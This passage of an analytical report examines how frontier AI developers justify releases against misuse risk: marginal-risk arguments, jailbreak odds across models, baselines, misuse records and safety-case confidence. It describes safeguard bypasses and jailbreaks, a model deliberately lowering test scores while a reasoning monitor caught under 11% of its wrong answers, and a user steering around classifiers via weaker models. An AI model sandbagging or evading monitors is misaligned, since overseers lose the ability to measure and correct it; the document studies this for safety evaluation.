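It is much weaker evidence that the bypass was harmless in general, for several reasons:

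- It covers only the flaws in the report. The same bypass might have helped Fable 5 find flaws in other software that weaker models would miss.
- Anthropic does not say how many attempts each model needed or how much guidance it received. Confirming a flaw is much easier if someone points to the right part of the program.
- Anthropic had said the vulnerabilities were already known. A model might have read about them in its training data, which would reveal little about its ability to find new ones.
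- Five of the eight models that could write the exploit were Anthropic's own.

The last of these matters because a company allowed to cite its own products could justify each release by pointing to its previous one. Google DeepMind's detailed procedure refers to a "non-Google" model, and OpenAI's rules also refer to other developers. Only three of the eight models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, would meet that standard.

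A better test would use software whose flaws nobody has published. Independent testers could give Fable 5, with its safeguards bypassed, and the other models the same programs, time and instructions, then count the serious flaws that only Fable 5 found. If there were none in a large sample of programs, Anthropic's argument would be much stronger.

Even then, the result would apply only to the bypass, not to the whole release. Anthropic says Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards, can find and exploit vulnerabilities "more effectively than any other model". If that is right, no public model was as capable at this as an unprotected Fable 5, so Anthropic could not have used the marginal-risk argument to justify weak safeguards at launch.

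### More models give attackers more chances

An attacker who fails to jailbreak one model can try another, even if the two are equally capable and equally well protected. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of jailbreaking each model, and the chances are independent. With two models available, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. With ten, it is 65%, although each developer could truthfully say that its model is no easier to break than the others.

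The second release adds less if the first model is already easy to break:

| Chance of breaking the existing model | Chance of breaking at least one after a new release with a 10% chance | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 9 points |
| 12% | 20.8% | 8.8 points |
| 50% | 55% | 5 points |
| 90% | 91% | 1 point |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

In the second row, the existing model has slightly weaker safeguards than the new one, which would satisfy Google DeepMind's detailed wording, but releasing the new model still adds nearly nine percentage points. The marginal-risk argument works well only if the existing model is almost unprotected or the same jailbreaks work on both models. Developers can test for shared jailbreaks by trying each one they find on the other model.

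Monitoring is also weaker when several companies offer comparable models. A banned user can switch to another company's model instead of spending time regaining access. An attacker can split a plan across different companies' models so that no single company sees enough to become suspicious.

### Who is responsible when either model would be enough?

Now suppose that the same attackers can break both models, so a second model gives them no extra chances. In the worked example, either model alone adds 114 deaths a year, and both together also add 114. Once one model is available, releasing the other adds no deaths. Each developer can therefore cite the other's model and report a marginal risk of zero, even though 114 more people die each year than if neither had released its model.

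Philosophers discuss the same problem with an example in which two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed the victim. Neither shooter made a difference to whether the victim died, but few people would conclude that neither did anything wrong. The usual explanation is that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together cause harm.

The comparison with developers is imperfect, since they don't intend the harm and their models have large benefits. But it does show that the difference a release makes doesn't always settle whether the developer is partly responsible for a harm, and a marginal-risk calculation estimates only that difference.

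There are several ways to divide the harm between the developers, but none of them works well as a release rule. Assigning it all to whoever released first holds later companies responsible for none of it. Dividing it equally assigns 57 deaths to each of two developers. (The Shapley value from game theory, which averages what each party adds over every possible order of arrival, gives the same answer.) If the limit were 50 deaths per developer, both would fail. But if a third company released an equally dangerous model, each share would fall to 38 and all three would pass, even though the total number of deaths would be the same.

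The limit therefore has to apply to the harm from all the models together. No single company can enforce that, so it would take a regulator or an agreement between developers.

### The cost of holding back alone

The best reply to these objections is that a developer controls only its own releases. If a dangerous rival model is already public and nearly unprotected, withholding a similar one prevents very little harm. The developer loses revenue, its customers lose a useful product, and some of them may move to the less careful company. Defenders also lose a tool, although attackers can still use the rival model.

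Stronger safeguards are also expensive and can slow releases. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's safety requirements slow its releases. Google DeepMind argues that some measures protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

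This reply is strong when the competing model has almost no safeguards, but Google DeepMind's claim is too broad. In the table above, if the existing model has a 50% chance of being broken, releasing a new model with a 10% chance raises the overall risk by 5 percentage points. Releasing it with no safeguards would raise the risk by 50 points. One company's safeguards can therefore prevent much of the added risk even if a competitor's are much worse.

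The reply also supports releasing a model more than it supports weakening the model's safeguards. A company that already has a good classifier can usually release the model and keep the classifier running. Lowering the standard makes sense only if the extra protection is burdensome and prevents almost no harm.

Competition doesn't always stop companies from holding a model back. In the same post, OpenAI says that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The post is mostly about models that act outside their instructions, so it is only indirect evidence about misuse.

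One developer also has to improve its safeguards first, because none will if they all wait for their rivals. A company that holds back a model can publish its reasons and the standard it would accept from others, which gives governments and competitors something specific to adopt.

### Three baselines

A developer must also decide what to compare its model with. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) collects developers' capability thresholds, which use different baselines. Google DeepMind compares a model with a world without generative AI. OpenAI's biological and chemical threshold uses the tools available in 2021, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats that date. Since 2021 was before the first widely used chatbots, the two baselines are nearly the same in practice. Amazon compares its models with "other publicly available research or tools" and gives no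 date. Its example is internet search, but the wording could also cover other companies' AI models.

The choice of baseline could affect a release. Suppose the limit is 50 added deaths a year, and attackers would cause 75 deaths a year with no AI, 145 with the public models of some fixed past date, and 170 with today's public models. A developer wants to release a model that would raise the yearly total to 189. Another company then plans to release one that would raise it to 208.

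| Baseline | Added by the first release | Added by the second release |
|---|---|---|
| No generative AI | 189 − 75 = 114, fails | 208 − 75 = 133, fails |
| Public models at a fixed past date | 189 − 145 = 44, passes | 208 − 145 = 63, fails |
| Public models at the time of release | 189 − 170 = 19, passes | 208 − 189 = 19, passes |

With the last baseline, each release becomes part of the comparison for the next. Ten releases of this size would each pass, and together they would add 190 deaths a year. A fixed baseline prevents this gradual rise, but it may block a release that would make almost no difference to attackers.

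The baseline matters even more when it is part of a capability threshold. Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model that reaches no threshold needs no safety case. If the threshold rose with the abilities of public models, a developer could release a very dangerous model without having to argue that its safeguards work. Keeping the threshold's baseline fixed and considering comparable models later, when the developer has to set out its reasoning, is much safer.

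A developer should report a release's added risk against both a fixed baseline and today's public models. If the risk is acceptable only when compared with today's public models, the developer should state in the safety case that AI already adds more risk than the limit allows and that this release would add slightly more. The decision-maker could still approve the release as an exception, under conditions like OpenAI's three. They should list the rival models the approval relies on, and the approval should expire if those models' developers withdraw them or substantially improve their safeguards.

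## What does the record of past misuse tell a developer?

The availability of comparable models affects how much difference a release makes to each attacker, but the risk also depends on how many attackers there are. Developers can estimate that number from the record of past incidents, which is Google DeepMind's fifth consideration. The more often people attempt misuse, the stronger the safeguards need to be.

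An error in the number of attempts counted per year can decide whether a model needs safeguards at all. In the earlier worked example, ten attempts a year with the protected model add 114 expected deaths, which is too many if the limit is 50. With four attempts, the same safeguards would pass, at about 46 deaths. With one attempt, the developer could remove the safeguards, because even an unprotected model would add only 49.5.

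The developer of the first model to reach a capability threshold has no record of how such a model is misused, so it has to rely on records of how people misused weaker models or carried out attacks without AI.

### Attempts, evasions, attacks and harm

A count of past misuse can refer to four different quantities:

- attempts, the number of people who seek harmful help from a model
- successful evasions, the number who get it
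- attacks, the number who then carry out what they planned
- harm, such as deaths or stolen money

Google DeepMind's example concerns attempts, but later stages of misuse are often easier to see, and the numbers can differ greatly between stages. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for missiles. The safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all, and the group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. This attempt partly evaded the safeguards but caused no known harm. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two operations that posted ChatGPT's output on social media. Most of the posts the company found got little or no engagement.

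Few recorded cases of harm support weaker safeguards if few people tried to misuse the model, but support keeping the safeguards if many people tried and the safeguards stopped them.

### What developers have found

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In September 2025, the company detected a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, using Claude against roughly 30 organisations. It confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but it overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, so the hackers had to check its claims.

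GTG-1002 could count as one attempt, 30 attacks or a handful of successes, depending on the unit. Such counts can also go out of date quickly. In mid-2025, there was no documented case of a large-scale attack that AI had mostly carried out. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting the same approach among every class of attacker it had investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses a larger sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample excludes banned accounts with too little detail to classify. About 69% of the account holders used Claude to develop tools for attacks, but only 54 (about 6%) used it to move through a network they had already broken into, so most of this record is about preparation. The share of accounts rated medium risk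 or above rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Anthropic's staff and software produced the ratings, and Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts networks instead of accounts. Its total of more than 40 since February 2024 includes scams and influence operations, so it can't sensibly be added to Anthropic's 832. Google has reported the first attacker it has found with a zero-day exploit (one for a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about) that it believes was developed with AI. Google may have stopped the attacker before any widespread use, so the case might add nothing to a count of harm, but it is still an important warning.

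Anthropic's September report describes five cases of possible weapons-related misuse of its platform in biology, which the company believes are the first such evidence any business has made public. All five involve working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. One case raised concern partly because international compliance assessments had already questioned the work of the country involved on the same class of toxins. A reviewer could reasonably count all five cases as attempted misuse, or none of them. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity associated with adversarial states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

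### Chemical and biological attacks before AI

Records of attacks without AI go back much further. The *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Data Suite* from START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, contains 593 events involving violent non-state actors between 1990 and 2024, or about 17 a year, though some may not be attacks. START's *Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) database* contains 517 events, including failed attempts and plots, and fewer than half involved actual use of a weapon.

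Estimates of the annual number of biological events differ about sixfold. *From pandemics to preparedness* cites 33 terrorist attacks between 1970 and 2019, or 0.7 a year, while *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear* weapons finds 123 events between 1990 and 2020, or four a year. The second count probably uses a wider definition. Rates also depend on the years chosen. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* records 32 chemical incidents in 2016 but three to five a year in 2020 and 2021.

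Very few biological attacks have killed anyone. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* draws on a 2015 risk analysis that listed 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014. Only the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States caused deaths, killing five people. If deadly attacks happen at a steady rate, one in 43 years gives a 95% confidence interval from one every eight years to one every 1,700 years.

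Before relying on a low rate of past attacks, a developer has to ask why it was low. The Asymmetric Threats Analysis Center's *Global CBRN Data Suite and Portal* (2025) reports that sophisticated biological attempts are "extremely uncommon" and that the people involved in chemical and biological plots generally lack relevant skills. Weaker safeguards may be enough if attacks were rare because hardly anyone wanted to carry them out. But if the people who wanted to attack lacked the skills, a capable model could remove that obstacle, and the developer needs strong safeguards despite the low rate.

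AI has already made up for a lack of skill in cybercrime. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware that AI had written. START lists hundreds of events, yet biological attacks have caused few deaths, which suggests that lack of skill is at least part of the reason for the low toll in biology as well.

### How little a clean record proves

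If a developer's models have been public for three years without contributing to a mass-casualty attack, the rate of attacks they contribute to could still be as high as about one a year. This follows from the same 3/*n* rule that applies to red-team null results.

| Years without an event | Highest rate compatible with the record (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 3 | One a year |
| 30 | One in 10 years |
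| 300 | One in 100 years |
| 3,000 | One in 1,000 years |

If the tolerable rate is one attack in a thousand years, the developer would need 3,000 years without an attack to show from the record alone that it meets this limit. Combining several companies' records doesn't help. Ten companies with three attack-free years each could put the upper bound at one attack per ten years for each company, but that still allows one attack a year across all ten.

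A clean record is weak evidence that misuse is rare. Suppose a reviewer thinks the true rate of misuse is equally likely to be once in ten years or once in a thousand years. After three years without misuse, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to 43%.

The record is even shorter for the newest models. In its September report, Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. The report covers activity up to August 2026, and Fable 5 had returned from its suspension on 1 July. Even if Anthropic's staff missed nothing, finding no cases in two months is compatible with an underlying rate of 18 a year.

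A long record of minor incidents can also mislead, because most of the expected harm may come from an event too rare to appear in it. Suppose there is one biological attack a year, and one in a thousand kills 10,000 people. Those rare attacks cause an average of ten deaths a year, yet a 50-year record has a 95% chance of containing none of them.

### What distorts the counts

Attackers who hide well are missing from the record of past misuse. Anthropic describes a platform that let virologists use Claude covertly from countries the company doesn't serve, partly through a service that stored no conversations. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days.

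Even the attackers a company catches are hard to count. One account that Anthropic investigated belonged to a reseller serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, while a single group of Russian drone developers had nine accounts, so the number of accounts could be higher or lower than the number of people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that some attackers use different models at different points in an operation, so the same attacker may also appear in several companies' records.

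Terrorism databases also have gaps. The Global Terrorism Database relies on media reports. *Regional Variation in Causes of Injuries among Terrorism Victims* argues that under-reporting is probably modest overall, but a quietly abandoned biological plot is much easier to miss than a bombing.

A company that doesn't look for misuse will report none. Before Anthropic's September report, no AI company seems to have published a case of possible biological weapons misuse, but this was no evidence that such cases were rare. If developers with few reported attempts can use weaker safeguards, they also have an incentive to cut their investigations teams, since they would save money on both the teams and the safeguards.

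Most of the record of past misuse comes from weaker models, which gave attackers less reason to try, and from models with safeguards, which lowered some of the counts. Suppose a developer sees two successful attacks a year because its safeguards stop nine out of ten. If it concludes that attacks are rare and removes the safeguards, it should expect 20 a year, plus any from people the safeguards had discouraged.

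Safeguards can also push misuse towards other models. Anthropic found a researcher planning work on bird flu in mammals who had exchanged thousands of messages with two of the company's weakest models, because classifiers on the stronger ones would have blocked the work. A developer that counted misuse only on the stronger models would have missed this person's interest. Counting blocked requests would help, but not if someone knows about the classifiers and never tries the stronger models.

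### Cyberattacks and biology

Cyberattacks are frequent enough for a developer to detect a change in their rate from the record. Guru and colleagues' sample has about 200 accounts every three months, and at that pace a 30% rise from one quarter to the next would be unlikely to be due to chance. A developer that saw such a rise could check whether its detection had improved and, if not, raise the number of attempts in its risk estimate. Bioterrorism is much rarer. At one incident a year, a developer would need about ten years of data to have a good chance of noticing that the rate had doubled.

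Cyberattacks also leave victims who can confirm what happened. Anthropic reports that criminals using Claude stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology company. Firms that investigate break-ins collect evidence independently of AI developers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines evidence from Mandiant's investigations and from the use of Gemini. In biology, a plot may leave no sign outside the developer's own logs until it is well advanced.

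I would therefore use the record of cyber misuse to raise or lower a developer's estimate of ordinary crime, such as extortion and data theft. The record is much less informative about an attack that disables a power grid, which is rare for the same reasons as a biological disaster. For these rare events, a rise in serious attempts is a good reason to strengthen safeguards, but developers shouldn't weaken them just because the count is low. They have to rely instead on threat models and expert forecasts, which are uncertain.

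### What developers should log and share

A usable record needs the number of people at each of the four stages, the model and safeguards they faced, and an estimate of how much the developer missed. For example, a developer could publish something like this:

> From January to June, we identified 40 people who sought help with biological weapons from this model. The safeguards stopped 36. We know of no attack by the other four. We monitored 80% of use and caught 14 of the 20 simulated attempts we planted.

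A reader can correct the count for what the developer missed. Monitoring covers 80% of use and catches about 70% of attempts there, so the best estimate is 40 / (0.8 × 0.7) = 71 people. The 70% figure comes from only 20 simulated attempts, so the true detection rate could be anywhere from 46% to 88%, which gives a range of 57 to 109 people. The real number may be higher, because attackers have a reason to prefer the 20% of use that nobody monitors.

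Developers should also record how they found each case. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists four sources: detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. If most cases come from partners, the company's own monitoring is probably missing many others. Developers should record abandoned and failed plots too, since the Asymmetric Threats Analysis Center thinks they may reveal more about terrorists' abilities than successful attacks do.

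Companies could estimate the total number of cyberattacks that involved AI models by comparing lists. Suppose AI developers know of 100 break-ins that involved their models, investigators know of 50, and ten are on both lists. The developers found a fifth of the investigators' cases, so if they found a fifth of all cases, the total is about 500. If conspicuous attacks are more likely to be on both lists, the true total is higher. To match cases, companies would have to share details of victims and suspects, probably through a trusted outside body that could also remove duplicates. Guru and colleagues have already contributed aggregate results to Verizon's annual report on data breaches, but these are not enough to match cases.

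All of this requires developers to keep some users' conversations, which reduces privacy. It also penalises companies that search harder, because they will find more attempts and, under Google DeepMind's rule, need stronger safeguards than rivals that barely look. One remedy is to let a developer claim that attempts are rare only if it publishes its detection rate along with the count.

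## How much evidence is enough, and how should it be weighed together?

A developer may have hours of red-teaming, an estimate of deaths per year, a list of vetted customers and a count of banned accounts. These don't share a unit, and none is enough to decide whether to release the model. The developer also needs a way to combine the evidence and a standard to judge it against.

### Standards in words

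The large developers set qualitative standards for how safe a dangerous model must be before release. Google DeepMind requires safeguards to reduce the added likelihood of harm to "an acceptable level". Under its proportionality clause, staff must judge each safeguard's effects "holistically" and in proportion to the expected impact of the risk. This could mean that graver dangers need stronger safeguards, which is sensible. It could also let the company stop adding safeguards once they slow innovation too much, even if the risk is still high. Google DeepMind does weigh innovation this way when it considers model theft. For models at its critical level for cyberattacks, it says that defenders could adapt to a theft, so stricter security than it recommends is probably not worth the harm to innovation.

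Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective 8 July) separates what Anthropic will do from what it thinks every developer should do. If a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known type of chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that the developer make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For its own such models, it promises classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, along with access controls, red-teaming and bug bounties. It expects to meet its own recommendation too, but doesn't guarantee it.

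The promise about classifiers is unusually easy to test because one red team could attack both the old and the new ones. But the standard is only relative. If better attack methods halve the time needed to break the old classifiers, new ones that can be broken just as quickly would still meet it.

Anthropic's own plans differ more from its recommendations for developers when a model could replace the rare experts who can design new weapons. It thinks developers should make it unlikely that even well-resourced groups can reliably jailbreak such a model. Anthropic itself plans to apply its existing level of protection to more kinds of request and to help policymakers prepare.

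Anthropic's previous policy committed it to keeping its own models' risk acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) concludes that honesty about the limits of acting alone is better than promises a company won't keep. But it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The new policy requires Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the overall risk from its models and whether the benefits justify it. GovAI finds these valuable for transparency, though they rely largely on self-reporting.

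OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it promised stronger requirements for what this means in practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the same update, objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

Regulators increasingly rely on these documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains that developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice must give the EU AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for risk management. A California law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate document on how its practices fit both sets of rules. The fines also give developers a reason to write vague frameworks,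 because it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to keep risk "acceptable".

The same assessment, published in December 2025, scored 12 developers' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Every developer scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Under the assessment's criteria, developers should set thresholds in pairs, so that a measured level of danger in the model requires a measured strength in the safeguards. But developers often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The scores cover written commitments, not what companies do. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since revised their frameworks, but their current wording suggests that the criticism still applies.

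For example, a pair of thresholds (with invented figures) could require that if a model outscores most expert virologists, three approved red teams must each spend 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak in biology. The developer would have to use a risk estimate to explain why 1,000 hours is enough. Outsiders might dispute the figure, but they could tell whether the developer had met it.

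### Two verdicts from 2026

In the system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic argues by comparison with an earlier model. It says that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model, and has no new concerning alignment properties. (Alignment risk is the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions.)

A similar argument works for misuse. If Fable 5 was safe enough to release, a weaker model with the same safeguards and users should be too. Reusing the earlier safety case saves a lot of work, but the new case inherits all its weaknesses. The comparison also has to hold for each dangerous ability, since a model can be weaker overall and still better at one kind of attack.

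Anthropic compared the earlier Opus 4.8 with Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use. That comparison is evidence only about the models' abilities, because a model that is safe with a few partners may not be safe with the public. Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risks remained low "given our current mitigations" therefore also depended on the safeguards.

When one verdict depends on another, the developer has to update them together. In September, Anthropic raised its assessment of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cyber evaluations had made the company less certain. The argument for Opus 5 had relied on the older rating of Fable 5.

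OpenAI could not make this kind of argument for GPT-6 Astra, which was much better at hacking than its predecessor. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cyberattacks. By the model's release in September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met this level. The cybersecurity part of Astra's safety case therefore depends on safeguards and limited access.

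In biology, OpenAI combines two kinds of argument. It treats Astra as High, the level below Critical, and keeps the matching safeguards because the model might help novices. It also argues that Astra doesn't need Critical safeguards because it lacks abilities at that level, such as helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. Astra scored below OpenAI's thresholds on all four current tests for Critical abilities, and came closest on a protein-design test, where it scored 0.53 against a threshold of 0.60. But OpenAI says three of the thresholds were difficult to set, and it based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It also says that test scores are only a lower bound on a model's ability. The four scores are therefore weaker evidence that Astra lacks Critical abilities than they might appear.

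OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the seven most important points about the release. Most of them compare Astra with earlier models, such as the claim that it is "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks. The list is more credible because it includes an unfavourable comparison, that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor. But it includes no estimate of the remaining risk and no limit for it.

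Improving on the last model's safeguards is not enough if the new model is also more dangerous. If attackers are half as likely to get past Astra's safeguards as the last model's, but gain three times as much when they do, the risk rises by half.

### The claims that must all hold

Clymer and colleagues set out their example safety case as a claim tree. The main claim is at the top, the claims that support it branch out below, and the evidence is at the ends of the branches. In simplified form, Clymer and colleagues argue that the release keeps the risk below the limit because:

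- The assistant can add significantly to the risk only by helping novices along one known route.
- On that route, the risk stays below the limit as long as the safeguards remain in place, because:
  - The red-team tests do not make the safeguards look stronger than they are.
  - The developer has not overestimated how much time bans cost an attacker.
  - The uplift model does not underestimate the risk, either now or after a sudden failure of the safeguards.
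  - The developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month.
- The safeguards will stay in place for as long as the model is available.

The developer also has to show that next month's estimated risk is below the limit, but that estimate is only as reliable as the six claims.

The tree makes it easier to see which claims have little evidence. Red-teaming supports only the claims about the tests and the bans. Experts have to judge whether the model helps along other routes and whether the uplift model is cautious enough. The main evidence for quick corrections and lasting safeguards is the developer's own policy. A promise is weak evidence that a company can act in time, and a successful drill would be much better evidence, so Clymer and colleagues suggest practising the response before release.

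Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident in each of the six claims. If the claims are independent, the chance that all six are true is

0.95⁶ ≈ 74%

In the worst case, the errors never overlap, so each claim uses up a separate 5% of the probability. The chance that all six are true is then

1 − (6 × 0.05) = 70%

In the best case, a single mistake would make all six claims false together, and the overall figure would stay at 95%. This could partly happen if the same experts judged several claims. Shared errors help here because the case fails if even one claim is false, but they hurt when safeguards are layered, because an attacker has to get past every layer and a shared error could make them all fail at once.

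A reviewer should ask how bad each error would be as well as how likely it is. A 74% chance that all the claims are true leaves a 26% chance that at least one is false, but a false claim does not always lead to disaster. If bans delay attackers half as long as the developer assumed, the estimated risk rises but may still be below the limit. If the model also helps with an attack nobody considered, the estimate could be far too low.

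Even a small doubt about the argument can matter more than a very strict risk limit. Suppose a developer argues that the annual chance of a disaster is one in ten million. A reviewer is 95% confident in the argument, but thinks the chance is one in a thousand if the argument is wrong. The overall chance is about 5% of one in a thousand, or one in 20,000, which is 500 times the developer's figure. Further work to reduce the one in ten million would make almost no difference, so the developer should look for mistakes in the argument instead.

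### Trying to measure confidence

Standards for car electronics and aircraft software specify how much assurance work each level of risk requires. No such standard exists for frontier AI, so Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to measure confidence directly. They applied Assurance 2.0, a method by the safety researchers Bloomfield and Rushby, to the AI Security Institute's inability argument for cyberattacks.

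Assurance 2.0 has three stages. The developer first builds a positive case, in which evidence and reasoning support the main claim. Challengers then look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt it. Finally, the developer assesses whether the remaining doubts are small enough to accept. Developers can also attach a probability to each claim and combine the probabilities up the tree of claims.

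Barrett and colleagues tried this on a small fragment of the argument with seven parts. They combined the probabilities both by multiplying them and by adding up the doubts, the same calculations that give 74% and 70% for six claims. With either method, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each part to reach 95% for the fragment. A full safety case with 50 such parts would need about 99.9% in each to reach the same 95%.

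They doubt that anyone can justify such high confidence, especially about future events. An expert may be able to defend "very likely", but rarely has enough data to tell 99% from 99.9%.

Part of the problem is that everything in the fragment had to hold. Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers could do better by supporting a claim with several different arguments. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. To support the claim that its model barely helps novices, for example, a developer could run a laboratory trial and a separate study of where novices fail. The benefit would be smaller if the same experts designed both studies, because they might have made the same mistake in each.

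A developer can also make a weaker claim. Barrett and colleagues distinguish the probability inside a claim from confidence in the argument for it. A weather forecaster might predict a sunny day and add that such forecasts are right 95% of the time. Similarly, a developer could be much more confident that a model will cause less than $10 billion of damage a year than that it will cause none. But the weaker claim helps only if it meets the release standard.

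To make the probabilities easier to reproduce, Barrett and colleagues used AI language models instead of experts in the Delphi method, where participants give estimates, see each other's reasoning and then revise. An outsider can repeat the process and read the reasoning, but the process can still give the same wrong answer every time, and AI models often make similar mistakes. Barrett and colleagues think the approach deserves further research.

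They found it hard to produce credible numbers but thought that trying improved the safety case. Developers can get much of this benefit without a final percentage by ranking the claims by how doubtful they are and working on the most doubtful first.

### Finding and answering defeaters

A defeater can be evidence that a claim is false, or a reason to doubt that the evidence offered for the claim supports it. The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol were evidence against any claim that experts could not break the model quickly. The missing test of GPT-5.5's final safeguards was only a reason to doubt the earlier evidence.

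The developer's own staff tend to miss flaws in their reasoning, so Barrett and colleagues recommend giving people outside the company the explicit job of finding them. Once challengers have found a defeater, the developer can respond in several ways:

- Get better evidence. Astra got a perfect score on one public hacking test, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the vulnerabilities in training. It built a second test from vulnerabilities disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.
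- Change the system. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique that Amazon's researchers had used on Fable 5.
- Change the claim. Anthropic did this when it switched from universal to "critical severity" jailbreaks in its claims about Fable 5.1. The developer must then check that the new claim still supports the conclusion.
- Accept the doubt and record it, if it is too small to change the decision.

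Some defeaters are hard to answer. OpenAI tested whether Astra could deliberately do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. When told to, Astra lowered its score from 84.8% to 68.9%. When it was also told to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra hiding its abilities in this way.

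This weakens the argument that Astra lacks Critical abilities in biology, because that argument relies on low test scores. It doesn't refute the argument, since Astra was following instructions, and OpenAI's other tests suggest it is better aligned than its predecessor. But the case now depends partly on the claim that Astra would not hide its abilities unprompted, and a reviewer should add that claim to the tree.

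Barrett and colleagues propose prioritising defeaters by how much each would reduce confidence, whether it would break the logic of the argument, how likely it is to be right, and how much work it would take to resolve. Suppose one defeater has a 30% chance of being right, would lower confidence by 40 percentage points and would take two weeks to investigate. Another has a 60% chance of being right, would lower confidence by five points and would take one week. The expected loss of confidence is 12 points for the first and three for the second, so investigating the first is a better use of time, even though it is less likely to be right and would take longer.

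### What each kind of evidence can do

| Evidence | What it can support | What defeats it | When it should change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | The model is below a capability threshold | Unrealistic tasks, weak prompting, or a model that hides its ability | A score near the threshold means the developer needs safeguards |
| Human uplift trials | The model gives a certain group little help | Old models, few participants, or participants unlike the attackers | The plausible results all lie above or below what the risk estimate assumes |
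| A red team that finds nothing | Similar attackers will rarely succeed | Weak or rushed testers, or later changes to the safeguards | The testers would probably have broken weak safeguards |
| A confirmed jailbreak | The safeguards fail in at least one way | The answers give attackers no real help | It contradicts a claim the case needs |
| Automated evaluations | The safeguards resist known attacks, and an update has not weakened them | New kinds of attack, or graders that miss successes | A cheap attack works |
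| A risk estimate | The expected harm is below the limit | Inputs that nobody can check | The whole plausible range is on one side of the limit |
| Access limits | Few attackers can reach the model | Stolen accounts, contractors or malicious insiders | The developer has measured how many people get past the checks |
| Comparable public models | The release adds little risk | The other model is harder to break, or its developer withdraws it | The same tests on both models show that attackers gain nothing from the new one |
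| The record of past misuse | People rarely attempt serious misuse | Poor detection, or a record based on weaker models | Serious attempts increase. A low count should rarely justify weaker safeguards |

### Which evidence should count for most?

A reviewer should first check that the safety case makes every necessary claim, because strong evidence for the others can't make up for a missing one. For example, no amount of evidence about the approved users of Claude Mythos Preview would have covered the outsiders who got access through a contractor.

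Extra evidence helps most when it supports the least certain claim. If a reviewer is 99.9% confident in each of five independent claims but only 50% confident in a sixth, the chance that all six are true is just under 50%. Making the first five certain would barely change that chance, while raising confidence in the sixth to 90% would bring it to about 90%. Developers may be tempted to work on the stronger claims instead, because another month of red-teaming is easier to organise than a test of whether intruders can get an account.

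A confirmed failure should not be averaged with a null result. For example, FAR.AI's null result for GPT-5.6 Sol does not offset the AI Security Institute's universal jailbreaks, because the Institute had already shown that the safeguards could fail.

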